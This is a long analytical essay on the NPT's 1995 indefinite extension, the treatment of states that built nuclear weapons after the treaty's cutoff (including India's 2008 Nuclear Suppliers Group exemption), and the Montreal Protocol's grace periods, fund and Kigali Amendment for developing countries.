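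South Africa, which had dismantled its own weapons before joining, proposed the compromise. Its diplomats had earlier outlined an option that would have extended the treaty for successive fixed periods, each requiring a positive vote before it began. At a meeting in Pretoria on 1 and 2 April, Deputy President Thabo Mbeki decided that the treaty was too important to risk in this way and chose indefinite extension with a set of principles. Du Preez and another official drafted the principles overnight. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, then based his negotiations on the South African proposal.

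On 11 May the conference adopted three linked decisions without a vote. One made the treaty permanent. Another confirmed that review conferences would take place every five years; previously, a majority had to request each one. The third set out principles and objectives, including a treaty banning all nuclear tests, a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and further cuts in arsenals. To win over Arab states, the conference also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Unlike the extension, the promises that accompanied it were political commitments and not legally binding.

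Malaysia's delegate told the meeting there had been no consensus and that a secret ballot would have produced a different result. He called indefinite extension a "carte blanche" for the nuclear-weapon states. Syria refused to agree unless Israel joined the treaty. China, one of the five nuclear-weapon states, said that nobody should read the decision as perpetuating those states' right to keep their weapons.

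Many non-nuclear governments believed that the reviews and a periodic decision on extension were their only leverage over the nuclear powers, as the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) records. Their view is supported by the concessions that governments made as the conference approached, after moving slowly for years. In March 1995 the UN's disarmament negotiators in Geneva agreed a mandate for talks on banning the production of fissile material for weapons, and in April the nuclear powers made new security pledges.

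South Africa argued that non-nuclear states would be the first to suffer if the treaty ended, because it protected them from one another. A threat to let it lapse was therefore hard to believe. Dhanapala thought that even deciding the extension by vote would have been a "fatal blow", according to the PIR Center's *Secret Recipe of the NPT Longevity* (2025). But South Africa's argument works best against a single fixed term. Malaysia and its allies wanted renewing 25-year periods, which would have preserved the treaty and still given its members a regular occasion to bargain.

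Sources also disagree about how freely South Africa made its choice. The Acronym Institute reported at the time that South Africa had acted under pressure from the United States and its allies. Du Preez denies this and says letters from President Clinton and Colin Powell to Nelson Mandela had no direct influence on the decision. *A Subtle Call to Greatness*, a study of American policy in these years, argues more broadly that the end of the Cold War left the United States strong enough to entrench a regime that many states considered unjust.

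The non-nuclear states kept some leverage, since the reviews continued and any state could still leave. But they gave up their one collective decision that no nuclear power could veto, in exchange for promises they could not enforce. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in 1996, and it has still not taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Under the 25-year proposal, the next decision on extension would have come in 2020.

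## States that built nuclear weapons after the cutoff

The National Security Archive counts five countries that developed nuclear weapons after the first governments signed the NPT: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. The cutoff in Article IX(3) kept all of them out of the nuclear-weapon tier. Under the treaty, such a state can either give up its weapons and join as a non-nuclear-weapon state or stay outside. Only South Africa gave up its weapons. Other governments dealt with the remaining four case by case, through the UN Security Council, a group of nuclear exporters and at least one private understanding. States that built weapons after the cutoff generally fared better if a great power wanted them as partners.

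### South Africa

South Africa joined the treaty on 10 July 1991. Two years later its government admitted that it had secretly built six nuclear devices and dismantled them before joining. According to the Arms Control Association, observers saw the dismantling as preparation for the end of apartheid rule.

South Africa did not violate the treaty because it built and dismantled its weapons before joining in 1991. Article II binds a state only from the day it joins, and the treaty doesn't require a new member to disclose what it built earlier. The other parties learned of South Africa's weapons in 1993.

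The treaty offered South Africa no compensation for disarming beyond the ordinary benefits of membership, and it required inspections. South Africa did gain influence. Its diplomats supplied the compromise that made the treaty permanent in 1995. In 2025 it chaired the Cape Town meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 governments that agree common rules for nuclear exports (South African foreign ministry, DIRCO, *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2025). At the 2026 review conference, the South African government still claimed "moral leadership" from having destroyed its weapons, and in its speech pressed the five nuclear-weapon states on disarmament.

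Few other governments are likely to follow South Africa's example, because its rulers gave up a small, untested arsenal when they expected to lose power anyway.

### Israel

Israel could probably already build a bomb when it voted for the UN resolution commending the treaty in June 1968, but it never joined the treaty. Two years before the vote, a US State Department planning paper had argued that Washington had enough "leverage" to contain Israel's nuclear ambitions. The National Security Archive calls that judgement optimistic.

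Despite its leverage, the United States did not persuade Israel to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Historians generally accept that President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding in September 1969 that Israel would not test a nuclear weapon or announce that it had one, and that the United States would stop pressing it to sign. Israel has still not confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

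The understanding did not change Israel's status as a non-party to the treaty. But because Israel announced no test, the Security Council had no event to condemn, and friendly governments did not have to publicly defend an exception for Israel.

The silence about Israel's nuclear status, which had spared it a confrontation in 1969, contributed to the failure of the treaty's 2015 review conference. Everyone assumed that Israel had nuclear weapons, and its Arab neighbours in the treaty gained little from the 1995 resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In November 2012 the organisers of a conference on such a zone postponed it because the states of the region had not all agreed on an agenda. The 2015 review conference ended without a final document when the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada rejected the proposed terms for holding the postponed conference.

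### North Korea

North Korea is the only one of the five that built weapons after promising not to. It joined the treaty in the 1980s and gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993. On 1 April the IAEA declared that North Korea had broken its safeguards obligations. North Korea suspended the notice on 11 June, one day before the required three months ran out, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to give up its weapons programme. That agreement collapsed in 2002. On 10 January 2003 the government announced that it was leaving the treaty, and said the withdrawal would take effect the next day because only one day of the old notice remained.

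Article X does not say whether a state can suspend its notice of withdrawal and resume it almost ten years later, and a single day's notice gives other governments no time to respond. But the Arms Control Association notes that the UN and the IAEA later called on North Korea to return, which implies that it had left. If the withdrawal was invalid, North Korea is still a non-nuclear-weapon state and its arsenal breaches Article II. If it was valid, North Korea is a non-party like India, though it prepared to leave while it had a member's rights. The parties have never settled the question, and even the number of members is uncertain. The Arms Control Association gives 190, one fewer than the 2022 count, and the missing state is presumably North Korea.

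In 1968, before the treaty opened for signature, a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" as a member, withdraw, and then quickly build a weapon. The 2005 review conference discussed how to stop a departing state from using technology and material it had obtained as a member, but adopted no remedy. That September, North Korea promised to abandon its weapons and return to the treaty. It did neither and has since tested nuclear weapons.

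Diplomatic pressure on North Korea has faded. AFP saw the last draft of the 2026 review conference's final document and reported that negotiators had removed the expressions of concern about North Korea's programme and every mention of the "denuclearisation" of the Korean Peninsula, but the conference still failed (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026).

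### India's tests and Resolution 1172

India refused from the start to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi thought that India, between China and Pakistan, had to keep the option of building a bomb. Pakistan then refused to sign because India had refused.

India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada and heavy water supplied by the United States, both for peaceful purposes. Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explains in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2024) that Canada's agreement with India may have left room for a "peaceful" explosion, while the American agreement expressly ruled one out. India had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it.

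The countries that sold nuclear technology therefore responded outside the treaty. Seven of them formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, and American law blocked civil nuclear cooperation with India. At first the group let its members sell a reactor to a country such as India if inspectors could monitor that sale. In 1992, at Washington's prompting, it began requiring non-nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all the nuclear material in a country, before they could buy reactors, fuel or other specifically nuclear goods.

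This rule relied on the treaty's cutoff, which made India a non-nuclear-weapon state despite its 1974 test. The 1967 date had come to determine which states could buy nuclear goods from the main suppliers, including states that had never accepted the date. France was also outside the NPT when the group began, but it helped write the rules as a founding member.

India tested again on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. Both declared themselves nuclear-armed states. On 6 June the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1172, which condemned the tests (United Nations, 1998).

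In paragraph 11 of Resolution 1172, the Security Council recalled that under the NPT India or Pakistan "cannot have the status of a nuclear-weapon State". In paragraph 13 it urged both countries to join the NPT "without delay and without conditions", which meant joining without their weapons, since the treaty offered no other terms. The Council also endorsed a communiqué by the foreign ministers of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five countries whose nuclear status the cutoff protects and which can each veto Council resolutions.

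Most of the resolution is weaker than its condemnation suggests. The Council demanded that India and Pakistan conduct no further tests, but it only called upon them to stop developing nuclear weapons, stop work on ballistic missiles that could carry them and stop producing fissile material for them. It imposed no sanctions and set no deadline, and said only that it was ready to consider further how to implement the resolution. Neither country gave up its weapons.

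### The 2008 exemption

India's prospects improved because American policy changed. Hibbs writes that George W. Bush's cabinet picks were preparing civil nuclear cooperation with India before he took office in January 2001. They saw a democratic and increasingly wealthy India as a counterweight to China. In 2005 Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan for this cooperation. India would separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civil ones to inspection. The United States would seek changes to its own law and to the suppliers' rules.

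The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to the exemption on 6 September 2008, ten years and three months after Resolution 1172. According to the group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008), its members adopted the text by consensus after discussing an American draft. The exemption appears in the group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), an IAEA information circular.

The document first lists steps that India had "voluntarily taken". India was separating its civil facilities in phases and had negotiated an inspection agreement for them, which the IAEA's governing board had approved on 1 August. It had promised to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers, for the same facilities. It had set up export controls and would follow the group's guidelines. It had refrained from selling technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel to countries that lacked it. It was continuing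 its own moratorium on nuclear tests and was ready to work towards a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons.

In return, members of the group could sell India nuclear goods for peaceful use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards, despite the group's rule requiring comprehensive safeguards. The group's existing restraints still applied to exports of the most sensitive technology. Members also had to tell one another about the transfers they approved.

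India had met or partly met the Security Council's requests in Resolution 1172 on testing, export controls and negotiations over fissile material. It had not agreed to stop building nuclear weapons, stop producing fissile material for them, or join the NPT or the treaty banning nuclear tests, all of which the Council had also requested. The exemption required none of these and did not describe India as a nuclear-weapon state. It applied to India by name, so no other country could qualify by doing what India had done.

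The exemption also contains no automatic penalty. If India tested another device, it would break the moratorium listed among the reasons for the exemption, but the text provides only that members would consult and then act under the ordinary guidelines. Hibbs notes that cancelling the exemption would take a consensus, so a single member could keep it in force to protect India.

### Pakistan and the older contracts

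Pakistan received no such exemption. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States ignored Pakistan's weapons programme in the 1980s because it needed the country's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. That tolerance depended on the war and gave Pakistan no lasting rights. Pakistan's reputation was much worse by 2004, when its government confirmed that Abdul Qadeer Khan, its leading procurement agent, had passed uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan afterwards embraced export controls but has little record of applying them.

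Pakistan obtained reactors from China instead. Many members of the suppliers' group objected because Pakistan does not accept comprehensive safeguards. According to Hibbs, China answered that it had concluded the supply agreements for all these reactors before 1992.

This is a literal claim of grandfathering. The group's 1992 rule exempted contracts that suppliers had already signed. For a country that joined the group later, as China did in 2004, the exemption covers contracts signed before it joined. Such clauses are common in trade rules, because a government that cancels a signed contract may owe compensation and will find it harder to sell anything else. It is hard to decide what counts as a contract. A signed order for a particular reactor clearly does. But if a general agreement to cooperate also counted, a government could order more reactors under it decades later, and the exemption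 for old business would become permanent.

China's critics also cannot easily check the date of a contract they haven't seen. Unlike a nuclear test, a contract leaves no evidence outside the two governments that benefit from it. The group has no court to settle the dispute. Its guidelines are voluntary, and each member applies them through its own export licences. Hibbs reports that China was still exporting power plants to Pakistan in 2024, 32 years after the rule changed.

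Russia relied on a different exception when it supplied fuel for an Indian nuclear power plant after 1992, arguing that withholding the fuel would create a safety risk. Russia no longer needed that argument once the group exempted India in 2008, but China still needed an argument for supplying Pakistan.

### The five outcomes compared

The treaty's text made no concession to any of the five, so whatever a late arrival gained came from outside it.

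| State | What it gave up | What it gained | What the treaty's text conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six untested devices and any right to build more | Membership, civil nuclear trade and diplomatic influence | Nothing: it joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state |
| Israel | Declaring its weapons or openly testing them | An undeclared arsenal and an end to American pressure to sign | Nothing: it remains a non-party |
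| North Korea | The rights and standing of a member | An openly declared arsenal | Nothing: the UN and the IAEA called on it to return |
| India | Secrecy about its civil reactors, and some freedom over exports and testing | An arsenal, foreign uranium and nuclear trade with most suppliers | Nothing: Resolution 1172 recalled that it could not have the status |
| Pakistan | Its earlier opposition to export controls | An arsenal and Chinese reactors | Nothing: Resolution 1172 recalled the same for Pakistan |

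India and Pakistan are the clearest example of how much outside support mattered. Both refused to join the treaty, both tested weapons in the same month, and the Security Council responded to both in the same way. Ten years later, India could buy from nearly all the world's nuclear suppliers, while Pakistan depended mainly on one. Pakistan's record of spreading enrichment technology explains part of the difference, and American interest in India explains much of the rest.

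### The dispute over the exemption

The *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), issued the day the group agreed to exempt India, welcomed the end of India's "isolation from the nuclear mainstream" and called the decision a recognition of its non-proliferation record. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) denied that the exemption brought India into the mainstream and called it a "nonproliferation disaster".

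Supporters argued that the deal put more Indian facilities under inspection, as the political science blog The Loop summarises in *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access*. The figures partly support this. By April 2026, IAEA safeguards covered 16 Indian reactors that ran on imported fuel, according to Business Standard's *Australia to Uzbekistan* (2026). These reactors had a combined capacity of 6,380 megawatts, about 73 per cent of India's nuclear capacity. Some would have been inspected without the exemption, because foreign suppliers had already required inspections of the reactors they sold. But without some change in the rules, India would have had little reason to open the reactors it had built itself.

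Inspectors can confirm that India does not divert imported uranium to weapons, but they cannot visit the facilities that India classes as military. Imported uranium can also help a weapons programme indirectly. India mines its own uranium, but the ore is poor and production has struggled. Each tonne it imports for a power reactor frees a tonne of its own for other uses. India imported 18,842.6 tonnes between the financial years 2008–09 and 2024–25, or about 1,100 tonnes a year. These figures show that India had more of its own uranium available, but not whether it used that uranium to make more weapons material.

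Article III of the NPT requires safeguards only on what a member exports, and the exemption for India allows sales only to facilities under safeguards. This weakens the claim by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a campaign group, that the exemption violated the treaty. Critics had a better case based on the political commitments of 1995. Under the principles that the parties adopted when they extended the treaty that year, new supply agreements should require comprehensive safeguards, a condition that many of the same governments waived for India in 2008.

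WILPF also deplored US pressure on six governments that opposed the deal, and Hibbs confirms that Washington pressed some members directly. The consensus is therefore rather weak evidence of how many governments were content with the decision.

Critics are largely right that the exemption rewarded India for staying out of the NPT. India can buy uranium from the same sellers as the members that renounced nuclear weapons, and it keeps its own weapons. Australia had sold uranium only to NPT members, but it signed an agreement with India in 2014 and, in July 2026, the arrangement needed to begin commercial exports. Canada supplied the reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 device, and in 2026 the Canadian producer Cameco agreed to supply India with nearly 22 million pounds of uranium concentrate between 2027 and 2035.

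It is much less clear whether the reward tempted anyone else. No member left the treaty between 2008 and 2025, and a government considering it could hardly expect the terms India got. India had never promised to renounce the bomb, and the United States wanted its friendship enough to spend years changing the rules. Even so, India spent more than three decades under trade restrictions before it was exempted. A smaller country would probably face the same restrictions without later getting an exemption.

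The exemption has also produced less commercial gain than the debate over it suggested. India planned 12 nuclear plants with American and French firms, but Hibbs found in 2024 that none had materialised. Officials in the supplier countries blamed India's accident liability laws more than its absence from the NPT. India has, however, reliably obtained fuel under the exemption.

### India's blocked bid to join the suppliers

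The exemption let India buy under the group's rules but gave it no vote on them. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that India applied for membership in a letter dated 10 May 2016 and that Pakistan applied a few days later. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence research centre, lists "strategic legitimacy" and access to advanced technology among India's aims. Membership would do little for India's uranium supply, since the exemption already allows India to buy uranium. But because the group acts by consensus, India could veto any attempt to withdraw the exemption if it were a member.

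Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group could not agree on whether a state outside the NPT may join. Their 2001 guidance lists compliance with the treaty as one of five factors to consider, not as a requirement. John Kerry, then US secretary of state, wrote to the other members on 3 June 2016 that India was a "like-minded" state that deserved admission. Four days later China's ambassador in Vienna wrote to object to any formal discussion of the applications and called NPT membership "one of the prerequisite factors". Both letters appear in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid*. The loose wording of the guidance allowed the ambassador to treat a factor as something close to a condition.

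The group met in Seoul that month and made no decision. India blamed China. Diplomatic sources quoted in Business Standard's *India's NSG dream hits the Great Wall of China (Roundup)* said that South Africa, Norway, Brazil, Austria, New Zealand, Ireland and Turkey had supported China's objection, but Hibbs cites accounts in which China alone stopped the bid. If other members also objected, a deal between Beijing and New Delhi might not be enough to admit India. Hibbs found in 2024 that a significant number of members, including some that officially supported India, did not want to admit either applicant yet. South Africa's reported position is understandable, since it had given up its own weapons to join the treaty that India wanted the group to overlook.

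India wants the group to judge it on its own record. Pakistan and China want criteria that would apply to every state outside the NPT. Rafael Grossi, a former chair of the group who now heads the IAEA, drafted criteria for all future candidates, but one government objected on procedural grounds and others thought the draft favoured India. Whichever of India and Pakistan joined first could also veto the other, and a promise not to do so would weaken the consensus rule for admitting members, one of the group's most important decisions.

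India tried to strengthen its case by joining three other export-control groups between 2016 and 2018, which cover conventional arms, missiles, and chemical and biological goods. None of them requires compliance with the NPT. This has not clearly helped. An official from one member of the suppliers' group told Hibbs that India "has been difficult" inside those groups, but did not give details, which the groups' rules keep confidential.

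The group made no decision on any membership application between 2018 and late 2024, and Jordan and Namibia were also waiting. In May 2026, Ambassador Francisco Tropepi reported on the group's recent work to the NPT review conference on behalf of its chair, and did not mention the Indian or Pakistani bids (Tropepi 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi, on behalf of the Chair*). India was still collecting endorsements the following month, when Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to India's membership during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

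## How the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten more years

Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol let any developing country that met its criteria claim a ten-year delay, whereas India's access to nuclear trade rests on an exemption that names India alone. Article 5 also capped these countries' use of ozone-depleting substances during the delay. A fund to pay for the change and a ban on trade in these substances with countries outside the treaty gave developing countries reasons to join.

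### Who could wait, and on what terms

The limit of 0.3 kg per person a year in Article 5 (current text published by UNEP) applies to the chemicals in Annex A, the protocol's first list, which covers the five main CFCs and the halons, which were used in fire extinguishers. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. A kilogram of CFC-11 counts in full, while a kilogram of CFC-115 counts as 0.6 kg. A country of 50 million people could therefore consume almost 15,000 weighted tonnes a year and still qualify for the extra ten years. The parties have since reclassified several countries.

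The delay covers Articles 2A to 2E, which limit CFCs, halons and two solvents. Its stated purpose is to meet a developing country's "basic domestic needs", so the extra years were not meant to build up an export industry. Developing countries also got up to five more years to start licensing trade in certain chemicals.

During the delay, an Article 5 party could increase its use up to 0.3 kg per person a year for Annex A and 0.2 kg for Annex B, a second list. If four billion people had each used the full Annex A allowance, the total would have been 1.2 million tonnes a year. The delay was therefore safe for the ozone layer only if most countries stayed well below these limits.

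An Article 5 party's baseline for Annex A was its average consumption in 1995–97 or 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower. The 1987 text already named those years, so governments had time and some incentive to inflate their baselines.

Developing countries still needed a supply of the chemicals they were allowed to use while developed countries were closing their factories. As amended, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets developed countries exceed their own production limits to supply developing countries that qualify under Article 5. Until 1995, a developed country could make extra CFCs for them equal to at most 10 per cent of its 1986 output. From 1996, when developed countries had to stop using CFCs themselves, each could still make as much for developing countries as its average production for them in 1995–97.

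In 1999 the parties also agreed to phase out this production. Under the text reprinted with *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, it had to fall to 80 per cent of the 1995–97 average in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005, 15 per cent in 2007 and zero in 2010. The last three steps matched the cuts developing countries had to make in their own consumption, so supply and permitted demand fell together. A party that still could not get enough before its own limits began could ask the next meeting of the parties to act.

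### The two CFC schedules

The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A*, published by the UNEP office that administers the protocol, sets out both schedules.

| Step | Developed countries | Article 5 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze at baseline | 1 July 1989 | 1 July 1999 |
| Cut of 50 per cent | No separate step | 1 January 2005 |
| Cut of 75 per cent | 1 January 1994 | No separate step |
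| Cut of 85 per cent | No separate step | 1 January 2007 |
| Cut of 100 per cent | 1 January 1996 | 1 January 2010 |

Both groups could ask for exemptions for essential uses after the final date.

The freezes are exactly ten years apart, but the final deadlines are fourteen years apart, because the ten-year delay runs from the schedule that the parties adopted in London in June 1990. Under that schedule, developed countries would have stopped using CFCs in 2000, but they later brought their deadline forward to 1996. Under Article 5, such later changes would apply to developing countries only after a review of their situation, to be held by 1995, and on the basis of its conclusions. After that review, the parties kept developing countries on the London schedule plus ten years, so their deadline stayed at 2010 even though developed countries had moved faster.

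For the first ten years, most developing countries only had to stay under the ceiling. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report Of The Nineteenth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* (1999) describes the July 1999 freeze as the first control measure to apply to them.

The review also had to settle terms for chemicals that the parties had added later. In 1995 the parties decided that developing countries would freeze their use of HCFCs in 2016 at the 2015 level and end it in 2040. They later brought both dates forward. Under the current text, the freeze began in 2013 at the average level of 2009 and 2010, cuts of 10, 35 and 67.5 per cent followed in 2015, 2020 and 2025, and use must end in 2030 apart from the small servicing allowance. The parties also tightened the terms for methyl bromide, a pesticide. In 1995 they required only a freeze from 2002 for developing countries, and in 1997 they added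 a 20 per cent cut in 2005 and an end date of 2015.

For these two chemicals, the parties tightened the terms once developing countries had joined and begun to plan, although the review could have become a recurring chance to ask for more time.

### The Multilateral Fund

The original Article 5, also published by UNEP, gave developing countries little besides extra time. The parties promised to "facilitate" access to safer substitutes and to help provide aid, credits and guarantees for those substitutes. The article specified no amount and created no body to collect or spend the money.

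In the current text, paragraph 5 says that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations "will depend upon" financial cooperation under Article 10 and technology transfer under Article 10A. If a country has taken every practicable step and still cannot comply because the money or technology was inadequate, it may notify the secretariat in writing. The secretariat passes the notice to the other parties, who must decide what to do at their next meeting. Until that meeting, they may not start non-compliance proceedings against the country.

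A developing country that complains of underpayment is not automatically excused, since the other parties judge whether its complaint is sound. But the protocol's promise of funding is much stronger than the NPT's promise of nuclear assistance. Developed countries had reason to pay, because underpayment could give developing countries a credible excuse to miss their deadlines.

The developed countries that finance the fund split the contributions using an adjusted version of the scale that divides the UN's budget among its members, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026). The committee that runs the fund has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones, and the two groups take turns chairing it. Donors therefore cannot decide alone how to spend their contributions.

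The fund pays only the extra costs of complying, so a refrigerator maker could get help converting its production line to a new gas but not paying its ordinary wages. The 2016 amendment also bars the fund from paying any part of these costs that another international source already covers. Some of the money goes to governments, because a country needs officials who can license imports and report data before it can enforce a limit.

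The fund's budget comes in three-year rounds. The protocol's expert panel revised its estimate of what developing countries would need for 2027–2029 to $1.23–1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. In November 2026, the parties meeting in Kigali agreed on $695 million, which is 41 to 57 per cent of that estimate. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier rounds, according to the Ozone Secretariat's summary of the meeting. The total is 28 per cent below the $965 million for 2024–2026, which KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) describes as a record.

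The secretariat calls the package adequate. The leftover money partly supports this, because it suggests that projects have spent money more slowly than donors have contributed it. But the cut in funding comes at an awkward time, because ten developing countries, including India, must freeze their use of another group of gases, HFCs, in 2028, and most others must make their first reduction in 2029. If several of them miss those targets, they can cite the gap between the panel's estimate and the sum that donors accepted.

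### Why it paid to join early

From 1993, parties could not export CFCs to non-parties. A developing country that used CFCs but made none could therefore keep importing them from parties only if it joined, and developed countries had a special production allowance from which to supply it. Joining gave such a country better access to CFCs in the short run, as well as money to stop using them later.

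Restrictions on trade in finished goods added to the pressure to join. The protocol required the parties to list products containing CFCs and then, unless they objected to the list, to ban imports of those products from non-parties. A country that stayed outside could therefore lose foreign customers for its refrigerators. The parties also agreed to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, if they found a ban feasible. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports of the chemicals to non-parties when it calculated its own consumption, so each tonne it sold to them counted against its own limit, even before a ban on those exports began.

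These rules work only when most suppliers have joined, since non-parties can still trade with one another. The entry-into-force rule helped by requiring countries with most of the world's consumption to join before the protocol took effect.

The parties have also used the exception for outsiders that comply in practice. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/2* applied it to seven countries that had not yet joined the protocol's 1999 Beijing Amendment, including Kenya, Bolivia and Ecuador. This spared them the trade restrictions.

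Developing countries do not get extra time by joining late, either. Nepal and Mauritania joined the protocol's HFC rules in 2025, a year after their group's freeze began, and the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025* notes that the date they joined did not change the schedules.

### The Kigali Amendment's two developing groups

Phasing out CFCs and HCFCs increased demand for HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons), which do not harm the ozone layer but trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10–15 per cent a year, mainly because HFCs were replacing the older chemicals and the world was buying more cooling equipment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). On 15 October 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed to cut HFCs.

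A single delay for all developing countries was no longer enough to get a deal, so the Kigali Amendment split them into two groups. It also split developed countries into two. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2* lists the ten countries in the later developing group (Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) and the five in the later developed group (Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan). The schedules below come from the text in the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). Each country's cuts are measured from its own baseline.

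| | Most developed countries | Five later developed countries | Most developing countries | Ten later developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFC use counted in baseline | Average of 2011–13 | Average of 2011–13 | Average of 2020–22 | Average of 2024–26 |
| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15 per cent | 25 per cent | 65 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Freeze | None | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10 per cent, 2019 | 5 per cent, 2020 | 10 per cent, 2029 | 10 per cent, 2032 |
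| Next cuts | 40 per cent, 2024; 70 per cent, 2029; 80 per cent, 2034 | 35 per cent, 2025; 70 per cent, 2029; 80 per cent, 2034 | 30 per cent, 2035; 50 per cent, 2040 | 20 per cent, 2037; 30 per cent, 2042 |
| Final cut | 85 per cent, 2036 | 85 per cent, 2036 | 80 per cent, 2045 | 85 per cent, 2047 |

The HFC baseline for developing countries is more complicated than the CFC one. It adds 65 per cent of the HCFC baseline to past HFC use, because these countries still used a lot of HCFCs in the 2010s and would need HFCs to replace some of them. The limits are in carbon dioxide equivalents, so a country can comply partly by switching to a gas that causes less warming. A tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of HFC-152a as 124.

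India and the other nine countries got a later start and a schedule that leaves the largest cut until the end. They may still use 70 per cent of their baseline from 2042 to 2046, and the limit drops to 15 per cent in 2047. Most of the effort therefore falls to governments that will take office two decades from now. The amendment also allows exemptions for countries with very hot climates, under criteria that the parties set.

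The Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decision on possible compliance deferral for Article 5, group 2 parties* (2024), submitted in July 2024 by Bahrain, India, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, concerned a possible further delay for the later group. The secretariat's briefing of October 2026 still gives 2028 as the group's starting date.

The amendment also eased the pressure on countries outside it, since its ban on HFC trade with non-parties takes effect only in 2033. Even so, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by November 2026, according to a second report from allAfrica. The 22 that had not included Iran, Iraq and Qatar, three of the ten countries with the easiest terms. So many countries may have joined seven years before the ban because they feared it, or because money and long schedules were enough without it, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

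### Results, and what the data miss

The secretariat says the protocol has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances worldwide. That could not have happened if developing countries had treated their delay as permanent.

Early results for HFCs are also good. By October 2026 almost all parties had met their first targets, and the fund had approved first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries, worth a total of $174.5 million. World production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. In developing countries the decline began in 2023, a year before the freeze took effect for most of them, although part of the decline may have come from the end of buying that had inflated the 2020–22 baselines. According to a projection in the secretariat's briefing, annual HFC emissions would have almost tripled without the amendment, from 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2020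 to 4.26 billion in 2050.

Governments supply the production and consumption figures, but atmospheric measurements provide an independent check. HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, warms the planet 14,800 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment has required the governments of manufacturing countries to ensure that it is destroyed "to the extent practicable". Scientists still measure more HFC-23 in the air than official reports account for.

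Air samples can show that someone is emitting more than governments admit, but finding the source requires monitoring stations in the right region. At the November 2026 meeting, the parties could not agree on arrangements for new stations in poorly covered areas, particularly in the Global South. They also failed to agree on measures to improve licensing, data reporting and the fight against illegal trade, although African governments and a group including Canada and the European Union had each proposed such measures in July. On HFC-23, they encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis.

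### Why the delay was tolerable

The damage from CFCs depends on how much accumulates in the atmosphere over decades, so extra years of use by countries that started from low levels slowed the ozone layer's recovery but did not prevent it. Wikipedia's article *Montreal Protocol* gives projected dates for a return to 1980 levels: about 2040 across much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Both are decades after the last CFC deadline, so recovery was always going to be slow. With a ten-year grace period on making nuclear weapons, by contrast, countries could have built new arsenals before the ban applied to them.

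Developing countries could also expect substitutes to be available when their cuts began. By then, developed countries had stopped using CFCs and their industries had worked with the substitutes for years. The delay let poorer countries avoid switching when the alternatives were new and the change was most expensive. The secretariat gives a similar reason for including HFCs, since substitutes existed for many uses in 2016, though not all. HFCs remain difficult to replace in inhalers and aircraft fire suppression. If no substitute is in sight, a grace period may only delay a country's refusal to comply.

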